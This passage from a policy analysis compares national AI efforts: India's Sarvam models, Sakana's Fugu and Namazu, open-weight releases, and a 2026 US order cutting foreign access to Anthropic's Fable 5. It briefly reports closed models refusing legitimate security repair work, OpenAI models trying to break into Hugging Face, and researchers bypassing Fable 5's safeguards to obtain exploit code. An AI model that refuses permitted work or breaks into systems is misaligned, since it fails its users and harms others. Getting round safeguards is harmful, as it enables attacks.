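India's government set aside 10,000 crore rupees, about $1.14 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission. Singh and Sengupta describe the state investing in computing infrastructure, which private firms use to develop open, multilingual tools. The mission invites proposals and supports the developers it selects, mainly with subsidised computing time, rather than holding a knockout contest like South Korea's. The selected developers include the company Sarvam and BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

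Sarvam announced its largest models, Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Sarvam 105B has 106 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion at a time. Sarvam trained both models entirely in India on the mission's computers and released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) calls them the largest models that India has pre-trained from scratch, so BharatGen's models must be smaller.

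Data was a constraint, as were money and chips. Sarvam AI found that most public fine-tuning datasets consisted largely of easy, repetitive and low-quality prompts, so it selected harder prompts and generated synthetic ones for subjects that had too few.

Sarvam's own benchmark results look strong. It reported 78.7% on GPQA Diamond and, with the help of tools, 88.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, according to AIgazine. In Artificial Analysis's tests, however, Sarvam 105B scored only 18 on the AAII and Sarvam 30B scored 12. Other open models similar in size to Sarvam 105B scored higher, including Mistral Small 4 with 27 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with 33. Artificial Analysis's chart of countries that April also showed India at 18, so no other Indian model it had tested by then had scored higher.

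The two sets of results are compatible because they mostly cover different skills. Sarvam 105B can answer difficult examination questions, but it completed only 1.5% of the tasks on a hard command-line test, where the similarly sized GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5%. On a group of tests in which models use tools to carry out tasks, however, Sarvam 105B scored 25 and GLM-4.5-Air scored 21. Sarvam M, the company's earlier model based on Mistral Small, scored 8.

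Epoch AI's data contained no Indian model in September, so only a minimum can be estimated for India's lag. Epoch gives gpt-oss-120B an ECI of 140.6, a level the frontier passed in December 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Sarvam 105B scored 15 points below gpt-oss-120B on the AAII, a gap too large to be due to chance, so it was probably at least 14 months behind the frontier at its release. The lag could have been considerably longer, because the data don't show how far below gpt-oss-120B Sarvam 105B would score on the ECI.

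Sarvam 105B was still the only model on Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* page in November 2026. No stronger Indian model had appeared, so the lag had grown to at least 23 months. The page gives no score on version 5.0.1 of the index. ApX lists Sarvam 105B at 9 but doesn't specify the index version. That is half the model's April score, almost certainly because the tests were harder.

### Indian languages, speech and cost

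The Indian government justifies these models mainly by their usefulness in India rather than their world rank. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) argues that models must learn from Indian languages, local data and local circumstances to be useful there. On this view, an index in English does not measure the abilities that matter for India.

The best evidence for the argument comes from speech and document reading. ICAI's *India’s Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders* reports that Sarvam outperformed Gemini and ChatGPT on benchmarks designed around Indian languages. It singles out Sarvam Vision, which reads text from images in several Indian scripts, and Bulbul V3, which turns text into speech. The results are plausible because American companies have less reason to collect recordings of Odia or photographs of Marathi land records.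 Such improvements would matter a great deal to people who cannot read easily or who deal with the state on paper.

But Sarvam Vision and Bulbul are specialised products, and their success does not show that Sarvam 105B reasons better in Hindi than a frontier model. A voice service needs good reasoning as well as good speech. Without it, a farmer who telephones about a crop disease may hear a perfectly pronounced answer that is wrong. A developer could combine Sarvam's speech models with an American or Chinese language model, which would give the farmer a better answer but bring back the dependence on a foreign supplier.

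Wrong answers are a particular problem for Sarvam. The combined score on AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives nothing for declining to answer. Sarvam 105B scored −60 and Sarvam 30B scored −72, so wrong answers outnumbered right ones by at least 60 in every 100 questions. Artificial Analysis found that both models attempted far more questions than their rivals did instead of declining. Better Hindi would not make up for this in health and education, the fields Sarvam most wants to serve, because users there often struggle to notice mistakes.

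Price is a better argument for Sarvam 105B. Artificial Analysis lists it at $0.04 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, while the median prices for large open models are $0.30 for input and $1.15 for output. At that price, an Indian state could afford to offer a service to millions of people who would never pay for a subscription. However, the low price may partly reflect subsidised computing, and Sarvam charged nothing in April. K2 Horizon, which scored far higher than Sarvam 105B, was also free in October.

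## Japan, and models built on other developers' work

Fugu-Ultra, a system from Tokyo's Sakana AI, works by sending tasks to models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It scored 50.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and 82.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June 2026, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026). The UAE's K2 Horizon, released more than two months later, scored 32.0% and 70.2%. If results that rely on other developers' models count as Japan's, Japan is well ahead of the UAE and close to the frontier.

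A company choosing a coding tool can take these results at face value, but a government can learn very little from them about whether its country could train the next model or keep the current one running during a dispute with Washington.

### Four degrees of independence

| What the developer does | If the foreign supplier withdraws | What a better model requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model from scratch | Nothing changes | More data, compute and skill of its own | Mistral Large 4, Sarvam 105B |
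| Further trains a foreign base model | The current model keeps working | A newer base model from somebody else | Namazu Small, Sarvam M |
| Distils a foreign model | The current model keeps working | Access to a stronger model's outputs | Some Chinese models, according to Anthropic |
| Orchestrates foreign models | The system loses that supplier's models at once | Access to the suppliers' newer models | Fugu |

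The categories can overlap, since a developer may pre-train a model from scratch and then post-train it on a foreign model's answers. Training from scratch also doesn't make a developer fully independent, since Mistral and Sarvam still depend on foreign chips.

Sakana is a useful case because it works at three of the four levels. At a symposium in October 2026, its chief executive, David Ha, described three pillars of Japanese AI sovereignty: pre-training, which lets a country build the technology from scratch; post-training, which fits models to Japanese values; and orchestration, which combines the world's frontier models with the company's own. Sakana AI (2026) announced at the same event that it would start pre-training. Until then it had sold only post-training and orchestration.

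### How Fugu assigns work

Sakana launched Fugu in two versions. The basic one, called simply Fugu, picks one model for each request:

1. A language model that Sakana trained as a coordinator reads the request.
2. The coordinator's last layer produces a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that represents what it has read.
3. A small extra layer turns those numbers into one score for each model in the pool.
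4. Fugu uses the scores to select a model, sends it the request and returns its answer.

The coordinator writes no text of its own, so choosing a model takes little time. In a long task, Fugu chooses again at every turn. On Terminal-Bench, it alternated between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, switching to Claude at critical points in the debugging.

To train the coordinator, Sakana ran every model in the pool several times on questions with known answers. It averaged each model's results on a question and converted the averages into target shares:

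target share of a model = e^(its average ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of e^(average ÷ τ) over all the models

The constant τ sets how strongly the shares favour the best model. If three models average 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on a question and τ is 0.3, their target shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Sakana then adjusted the extra layer and a small number of parameters inside the coordinator until the coordinator's choices came close to the targets. Shares carry more information than the name of the best model alone, because they also show when the second-best model is nearly as good.

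In a second stage of training, Sakana AI used whole coding jobs. It made many slightly different copies of the coordinator, had each one run jobs to the end, and combined the most successful copies into the next version. Sakana AI found that some models plan well but are unreliable when they edit files or use tools, a weakness that does not show up when they answer single questions.

Fugu-Ultra is slower and more ambitious. Its coordinator writes a plan of up to five steps in ordinary language. Each step names a subtask, the model that will do it, and an *access list* of the earlier answers that model may read. For example, two models could solve a problem separately, and a third could compare their solutions. The coordinator can also assign itself a step. In training, a plan scored 0 if the software could not read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to the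 right answer.

The access lists prevent a problem that Sakana calls orchestration collapse. If every model could see everything the others had done, the rest would follow the first one to act, so there would be little point in using several. Models can see the tools used in earlier rounds of the conversation, so they don't have to repeat searches.

### How much the coordinator adds

The pool in June included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Sakana AI compared Fugu-Ultra with all three.

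| Test (scores in %) | Fugu-Ultra | Best of the three models | Second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 73.7 | Claude, 69.2 | GPT-5.5, 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 82.1 | GPT-5.5, 78.2 | Claude, 74.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 93.2 | Gemini, 88.5 | Claude, 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder problems) | 90.8 | GPT-5.5, 88.4 | Claude, 84.8 |
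| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | Claude, 49.8 | Gemini, 44.4 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.6 | Claude, 84.2 | GPT-5.5, 84.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 95.5 | Gemini, 94.3 | GPT-5.5, 93.6 |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 58.7 | Gemini, 58.9 | GPT-5.5, 56.1 |
| tau3-Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | Claude, 20.6 | GPT-5.5, 20.6 |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 73.3 | GPT-5.5, 74.3 | Gemini, 72.7 |
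| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | GPT-5.5, 94.8 | Claude, 87.9 |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best single model on seven tests, tied on one and lost on three. Its average lead was 1.5 points. That understates its usefulness a little, because the best model differs from test to test and a customer would not always know which to pick. Still, the best single models already had nearly all of the capability that Fugu-Ultra showed. The coordinator added between two and five points on four of the five coding tests, but nothing on SciCode.

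The comparison is imperfect because most of the single models' scores come from their developers, while Sakana ran Fugu's tests using deliberately simple software. The basic version of Fugu scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, ten points below Claude, although it could have sent every request to Claude. Either the coordinator chose models badly or Anthropic's test set-up adds several points to Claude's score. If the set-up is the reason, the table puts Fugu-Ultra at a disadvantage on that test.

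Sakana also had Fugu-Ultra and three single models improve a small language model's training code, over 123 experiments each. Fugu-Ultra's average final error was 0.9774, against 0.9781 for the best single model. Fugu-Ultra's results varied by about 0.0019 across its three runs, so a difference of 0.0007 could easily be luck.

Early users disagreed about it. The Decoder collected praise for its code reviews, but also complaints about slow responses and a $200-a-month plan whose weekly allowance ran out in less than three hours of use. One user had both Fugu-Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 build a copy of the game Crossy Road. Fugu-Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Claude took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the user preferred Claude's game.

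### A score that follows its suppliers

An earlier test version of Fugu-Ultra used older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Sakana AI reported that this version scored 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 53.4% for the best model it was tested against. By June, Fugu-Ultra's score had risen by 19.5 points and the top single-model score by 15.8. Sakana had also improved its coordinator, and the testing methods may have changed, but Anthropic's progress probably explains most of Fugu-Ultra's gain.

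Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* also attributes the next update's gains of up to 7.9 points to the newest frontier models. Version 2.0 came first or joint first on five of eight tests and in the top two on seven, according to the *Sakana Fugu* product page. One of the five was SWEFish, an internal test that Sakana based on its own coding work.

Sakana needs about two weeks of training and evaluation before it adds a new top model to the pool, The Decoder reported. In one sense, Fugu therefore trails the best models on general sale by about two weeks, a far shorter lag than that of any other developer in the third tier. But this lag reflects how quickly Sakana can connect another developer's model, not how long a Japanese company would need to train an equally good one.

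Orchestration sometimes lets Fugu outperform the models its suppliers sell. Sakana says version 1.1 beat Claude Fable 5, which was not among the models Fugu combined, on complex coding and reasoning tasks. If independent tests confirm this, a country without access to the best model could close part of the gap by combining the next best models, though it would still need access to those.

### Namazu Small and its Nvidia base

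Sakana makes its Namazu models by further training foreign ones. Faisal (2026), in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*, says earlier Namazu work adapted open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek to Japanese language, culture and business. Namazu Small, which Sakana announced on 25 November 2026, has 30 billion parameters and starts from the base model of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Sakana continued the pre-training and did all the post-training itself.

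This method makes it easier to separate the two companies' contributions, because Nvidia also sells a finished version of the same base. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) gives results on 25 tests for Namazu, for Nvidia's version, and for Nemotron 3 Super, which is about four times larger. The averages by type of task are:

| Type of task | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron 3 Super | Namazu Small |
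|---|---|---|---|
| Research with web search (9 tests) | 49.3 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| Using supplied documents and following instructions (8 tests) | 53.9 | 56.4 | 67.1 |
| Knowledge without outside sources (8 tests) | 47.6 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| All 25 tests | 50.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

Sakana's training added about ten points more than Nvidia's on these tests, a substantial gain for a model that a company can run on its own machines. On LLM-jp LongBench, a test of long Japanese documents, Namazu scored 86.0, compared with 67.0 for Nvidia's version of the same base model and 60.0 for the larger Nvidia model.

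Namazu's lead over the larger model is less secure. It beat that model on 13 of the 25 tests, and without one web-search test, BrowseComp, its lead shrinks from 3.8 points to 2.4. Sakana also chose tests that suit the work it had trained Namazu to do.

Namazu is weak at recalling facts. It scored 6.8 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, and 8.0 on a Japanese version, while Nvidia's finished model scored 9.1 and 9.2. So even on the Japanese test, the model with a Japanese company's extra training did slightly worse than the American original. The larger Nvidia model scored 24.9 on that test. Models learn most of their facts in pre-training, and larger models retain more, so a developer that builds on a small base model also inherits many of its gaps in knowledge.

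This is acceptable for a company that wants answers from its own contracts, since Namazu is good at using documents it is given. It would be a poor choice for a school without a reliable internet connection. Sakana AI acknowledges that the model's knowledge improved less than its other skills and plans to work on it.

### Japanese developers that pre-train

Other Japanese developers took the slower route of building base models from scratch. Sacra's *Sakana Evolutionary Model Merge Advantage* contrasts Sakana with SoftBank (whose models are called Sarashina) and Preferred Networks (PLaMo), which must book chips, prepare data and go through long rounds of tuning. The telecoms company NTT and LLM-jp, an open research project led by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, also train their own models.

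These developers are the right ones to examine for Japan's ability to pre-train, but Epoch AI's September data include none of their models, so there is no sound way to express Japan's lag in months. Sakana's many published results cannot replace the missing data because they depend so heavily on American pre-training.

Sakana now intends to pre-train a model series provisionally called Sawara. It plans to release a small version in spring 2027 if the work goes well, and a larger one later that year. EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) says building from scratch will give the company control over the data and training methods. Faisal reports that Ha told TechCrunch Sakana lacked only pre-training to be a "full-stack company". His long-term interest is in manufacturing and robots rather than chatbots.

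Ha calls foundation models one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history, and he told CNBC that Sakana chose not to spend its early money on training large ones. According to *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产* (杨, 2026), he now thinks training from scratch is becoming feasible as costs fall.

Both parts of that argument can be true, but they support only a modest aim. Matching last year's best model gets cheaper, and such a model may be good enough for a factory, but training a frontier model gets more expensive each year. Sawara could make Sakana more independent without bringing Japan any closer to the leading laboratories, and its first models may well score lower than Fugu.

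### The same distinction outside Japan

South Korea tried to make independence a requirement of its national contest. In January 2026, the ministry removed Naver Cloud for reusing a Chinese vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models. A vision encoder converts images into numbers that a language model can process. Naver had trained the language model itself, so its entry falls between the first two rows of the table of degrees.

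The ministry had a reasonable case, since a contest to build models from scratch means little if teams can import finished parts. But a vision encoder is much easier to replace than a base model. If Alibaba had stopped releasing encoders, Naver could have kept the one it had and trained another without starting over. A better rule might penalise each borrowed part according to how long a team would need to replace it.

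The UAE's first K2 Think model had a much larger foreign component, because its makers built it by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen base models. Its strong mathematics results were therefore evidence of both its makers' skill in post-training and Alibaba's skill in pre-training. MBZUAI has used its own base models since K2 Think V2.

India's Sarvam also started with another developer's model, Mistral Small, before it trained Sarvam 105B from scratch. Sarvam 105B is much better at using tools than the adapted model, though it is also several times larger. But Mistral Small 4, a direct successor to the model Sarvam had adapted, scored higher than Sarvam 105B on the AAII in the spring. Sarvam might have offered its users a better model that year if it had kept adapting Mistral's.

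Sarvam, MBZUAI and now Sakana have all moved from adapting foreign models to pre-training their own. Adapting models first let them learn post-training and win customers before they took on the expense of pre-training. A developer's heavy reliance on foreign models one year is therefore a poor predictor of its reliance the next.

Distillation is harder to check than the other kinds of borrowing. Outsiders can compare two models' parameters and often find a shared base, but a student model has its own parameters, and its answers may resemble the teacher's because both models trained on similar data. Anthropic based its accusations against the Chinese developers on the accounts and exchanges it traced. A developer that distilled quietly, or from a model running on its own machines, might leave little evidence. A model accurately described as "trained from scratch" in pre-training can therefore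 still have learned a lot from a foreign teacher.

### Does the origin of a capability matter?

For most users, it matters very little whether developers in Tokyo or San Francisco deserve the credit. A Japanese firm that uses Fugu to review code gets better reviews either way. It can also exclude particular suppliers for privacy or legal reasons, which gives it more control than a contract with one American laboratory would. Japan's economy ministry supported the research behind Namazu Small, and the public arguably got good value, because Sakana did not have to repeat work that Nvidia had already given away.

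Insisting on a national origin can leave users worse off, as Leicht warned and as the comparison between Sarvam and Mistral suggests.

The origin of a system's capability starts to matter when the supply changes, because anyone using a borrowed capability depends on another developer's future work. Fugu improved between the spring and August because three American companies kept releasing better models and selling them to a company in Tokyo. Namazu Small could start from a strong base because Nvidia chose to publish one. None of these suppliers has promised to continue, and a score measures only what the system can do on the day of the test.

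Sakana's statements have moved towards this second view. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, the launch announcement in June, presented orchestration as a realistic blueprint for AI sovereignty and promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". In late November the company set up a defence subsidiary and wrote that a growing number of critical defence technologies need to be developed, owned and operated at home (Sakana AI, 2026). Fugu is at best only operated at home. Sakana's decision to train Sawara suggests that it does not regard orchestration as enough either.

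### If Fugu's suppliers withdraw

Fugu copes best with losing one supplier. Sakana AI says the models in the pool are entirely swappable and that Fugu would route around any company that restricted access. Judging by the table of June results, losing the company with the best model on a given test would lower the best available score by an average of 3.3 points, about twice what orchestration adds. The drop would be negligible on charts and graduate science but more than ten points on SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI's and Google's models both scored far below Claude.

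A wider American order would be far more damaging. If an order like the June directive applied to every leading laboratory, Fugu's pool would lose Gemini, Claude and GPT on the same day. Using three separate suppliers protects Fugu against a price rise, a technical failure or a quarrel with one of them, but all three are subject to the same government. The Decoder noted similar objections to the sovereignty claim, since Fugu depends on proprietary models such as Claude Opus.

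Sakana would keep the coordinator, its training methods, its records of which models do well on which tasks, and Namazu. In June it planned to add open models and its own to the pool. The coordinator would need retraining, because it has mostly learned the strengths of particular models. Sakana already retrains its coordinators as new models appear, so this might take weeks rather than years.

The reassembled Fugu would be limited by the models that remained available. In late October 2026, the best models with released weights scored 32 on the AAII and the American leader scored 58. Combining several weaker models might add more than the 1.5 points that Fugu-Ultra gained in June, especially if their strengths differed, but it is unlikely to close the 26-point gap. Until Sakana has a strong model of its own, a complete American cut-off would leave Fugu only somewhat better than the best model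 with released weights.

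## Whether open-weight releases let middle powers keep pace

If the United States cut off all its leading models, a government in Paris, Seoul or Delhi would have to rely on its own country's models or on weights it could download. People who recommend downloading make three claims that need separate evidence. They say that open weights let a state use AI close to the frontier, that its developers can use them to build models close to the frontier, and that neither requires permission from abroad.

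### How close a state can get by downloading

In early 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, depending on how one converts Epoch AI's scores into time. With a four-month lag, a government can run on its own machines a model about as good as those American companies were selling four months earlier.

Few middle powers have domestic models that come close to that. Kimi K3, which is too recent to be included in those averages, was about four months behind the frontier when Moonshot released it in July 2026. By then, India's Sarvam 105B was at least 19 months behind. An Indian ministry that switched from Sarvam 105B to Kimi K3 would have moved at least 15 months closer to the frontier without training a model.

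An average over many subjects can hide a weakness in cyber-security, a subject that matters greatly to governments. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test AI models, examined how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems. They gave it access to a simulated company network and had it attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two best American models.

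The testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers of the American models face, and nobody was defending the simulated network. The results therefore show what the models can do, which is more than those customers would get. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

A gap of more than eleven steps may be compatible with a lag of four months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best public models of early 2026 completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company. In July, Kimi K3 completed 53% of the steps in a separate simulation. If the two simulations were about equally hard, which is uncertain, Kimi K3 was roughly half a year behind, and the frontier advanced a long way in that time.

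Defenders do have one reason to keep an open-weight model available, which is that the leading closed models often refuse security work. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did so on the repair test that Mistral reported. The Decoder noted that when OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off.

### What it takes to run a trillion-parameter model

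A chip can work only with parameters in its memory. Mistral Large 4 takes up about one byte per parameter. At the same precision, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 2.8 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes if the operator rounded each parameter to half a byte. An Nvidia B200 chip holds a little under 0.2 terabytes, so the parameters alone would fill about 15 chips, or 8 with the rounding.

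Each conversation needs additional memory because the model stores a record of the text so far, which can be up to a million tokens long for Kimi K3. The chips must also exchange data for every token they produce, so they need much faster links than an ordinary network provides. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips in one tightly connected unit.

A cluster of 64 chips is affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion and draw 130 to 180 megawatts. At the same rates, 64 chips would cost $2 million to $3 million and draw around 100 kilowatts, though a small buyer would probably pay more per chip.

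But one unit can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a whole civil service would need many. The 1,000 B200 chips that South Korea is providing to its three national teams would make only 15 units. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state needs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run open or licensed models for its government and critical infrastructure. Most third-tier countries could afford that, but a poorer country might not. Nearly all of them would have to buy the chips from American companies.

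A government with less money can run a smaller model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B fits on one chip, and in August 2026 it scored 52 on the AAII, compared with 63 for the leading model. There is therefore a good case that open weights put a state close to the frontier in everyday office work, but the case is weaker for cyber-security.

### Building on somebody else's weights

A developer that downloads a base model can skip the most expensive stage of training, as Sakana did with Namazu Small. But it starts as far behind the frontier as the base model is, and falls further behind during the months it spends adapting the model.

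Developers can also use open-weight models to generate training data. Someone who distils a model through a commercial service pays for every answer, and the supplier can close the account. Neither limit applies to a downloaded model. A student model can also learn more from each example, because the developer can see the probability the original model assigned to each alternative word, while a commercial service usually returns only the words chosen.

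But finished weights do not show how the model was trained. They come without the training text, the data mixtures the developer tried and rejected, or the tasks used for reinforcement learning. Engineers also can't learn from them how to keep thousands of chips working together for months when some fail every day. MBZUAI and the makers of Apertus try to fill this gap by publishing data and methods as well as weights. Their models are much weaker than Kimi K3, so the most useful releases for learning about pre-training are a poor starting point for anyone who wants a strong model quickly.

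The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain Kimi K3's wide gap on cyber tasks. This is plausible, because a model trained on another model's outputs cannot copy answers that the other model refuses to give, but it is only a guess.

Adapting a very large model is also much harder than running one, because the computer has to store how each parameter is changing as well as the parameter itself. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter. For Kimi K3 that is about 45 terabytes, which would take more than 200 B200 chips just to hold in memory. Less demanding methods train a small set of added parameters and leave the originals unchanged. This is often enough to teach a style or a specialised task, but it is less suited to adding a lot of new knowledge.

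This may be why third-tier developers have mostly adapted small models. Namazu Small, Sarvam M and the first K2 Think were far from the frontier. The third tier's best general models, Mistral Large 4, Motif 3 and K2 Horizon, come from developers that did their own pre-training, and even Mistral Large 4 scores below the best Chinese open-weight models. Open weights have helped followers build useful specialised models and learn post-training, but there is little sign yet that they help anyone build a general model near the frontier.

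### The June 2026 directive

What happened to two closed models in June 2026 did much to strengthen the argument that open weights free a state from needing permission. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

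Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the company received an order to immediately suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. Customers who used Fable 5 through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic rather than on the platforms.

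The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. If it is right, foreign users lost access to a general-purpose model because of a capability that was also available from a Chinese model.

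The legal basis was new and uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident.

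It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Users receive answers without seeing the weights or source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that distillation lets foreigners extract the technology from a model's answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on the export question, among others. Lawfare, however, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

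Access came back in stages. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, its model built for cyber-defence, to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, the general model, returned worldwide the next day after being unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign security partners, so Americans were the first to get it back.

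Anthropic made concessions to get this far. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models so officials could test them before release. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied lifting the restrictions to such commitments.

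### How allies reacted

The order came three days before G7 leaders met in France. President Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He pleaded with Washington not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that American companies would lose value if they could turn off access at will. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that in the meantime he explored a narrower solution, which would give trusted partners in allied countries the restricted models.

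The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AI capability had become the central question for national security. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) collected reactions from other European politicians, several of whom wanted Europe to develop its own models faster. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

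The European Commission had announced a plan nine days before the order. It aims for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software over ten years, and aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission had not decided how to finance it. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet its strong standard of European sovereignty.

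None of the politicians Nolan quotes proposed running Chinese open models, but customers may have been less reluctant. CEPA argued that the ban had sent European and Asian buyers looking for less erratic suppliers, and that these buyers are drawn to open models because no country can suddenly ban their use.

American controls continued after Fable 5's return. A June executive order set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let officials approve customers for their most advanced systems. Constantin (2026) wrote in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

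Downloadable weights are harder to control in this way. American export rules exempt software already widely available, an exemption that seems to fit published weights better than a model that stays on Anthropic's servers. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule, since abandoned, was the first to put model weights under export control, and it covered only closed weights. But several governments and companies can still affect which weights are released next.

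### Whether Chinese weights will keep coming

China supplies most of the strongest open weights. But as of late October 2026, Moonshot had promised to release the weights of China's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and had not yet done so. The model scored 14 AAII points higher than any Chinese model that states could download. Middle powers that relied on open weights would be able to run it themselves only if Moonshot kept its promise.

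| What could go wrong | Weights a state already has | Future weights |
|---|---|---|
| US chip rules slow Chinese developers | Still usable | Later or weaker |
| Beijing or a developer stops releasing weights | Still usable | No new Chinese models |
| A developer tightens its licence | Usually usable on the old terms | May require payment or permission |
| A government bans Chinese models | Illegal wherever the ban applies | Illegal wherever the ban applies |

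The first danger became more serious on 19 November with a new American rule. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not need to import any. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the rule, which requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

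Suppose each new model is four months behind the frontier at release. If a new model comes out every six months, users' lag grows from four months to ten before the next one arrives, and averages seven. If one comes out every twelve months, the lag grows to sixteen and averages ten. That estimate is optimistic, because a developer with less computing power would probably also start further behind. DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai might fill some of the gap, but the same rule applies to them. The rule requires licences and does not ban access outright, so Moonshot may keep some access.

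Beijing could also restrict releases itself, though it has no such policy yet. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who speculate that it might do so if, for example, somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Companies may also hold models back for commercial reasons, since those that give models away to win users may well stop once they have them. Alibaba already offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an online service, according to Epoch AI's data from May.

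Licences vary even among one company's models. Epoch classes use of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted and use of the later Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. Kimi K3 has a custom licence that lets third parties run it on their own infrastructure, according to TechInformed. Such terms matter more to a national cloud company that wants to sell a model to hospitals and banks than to a ministry that runs one for its own staff.

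Of these dangers, only a ban on Chinese models could take away something a state already has. In July, reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open weights set off heavy lobbying. A letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies asked the government to base any safeguards on what a model can do and who uses it, rather than on whether its weights are published. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case to officials the same week.

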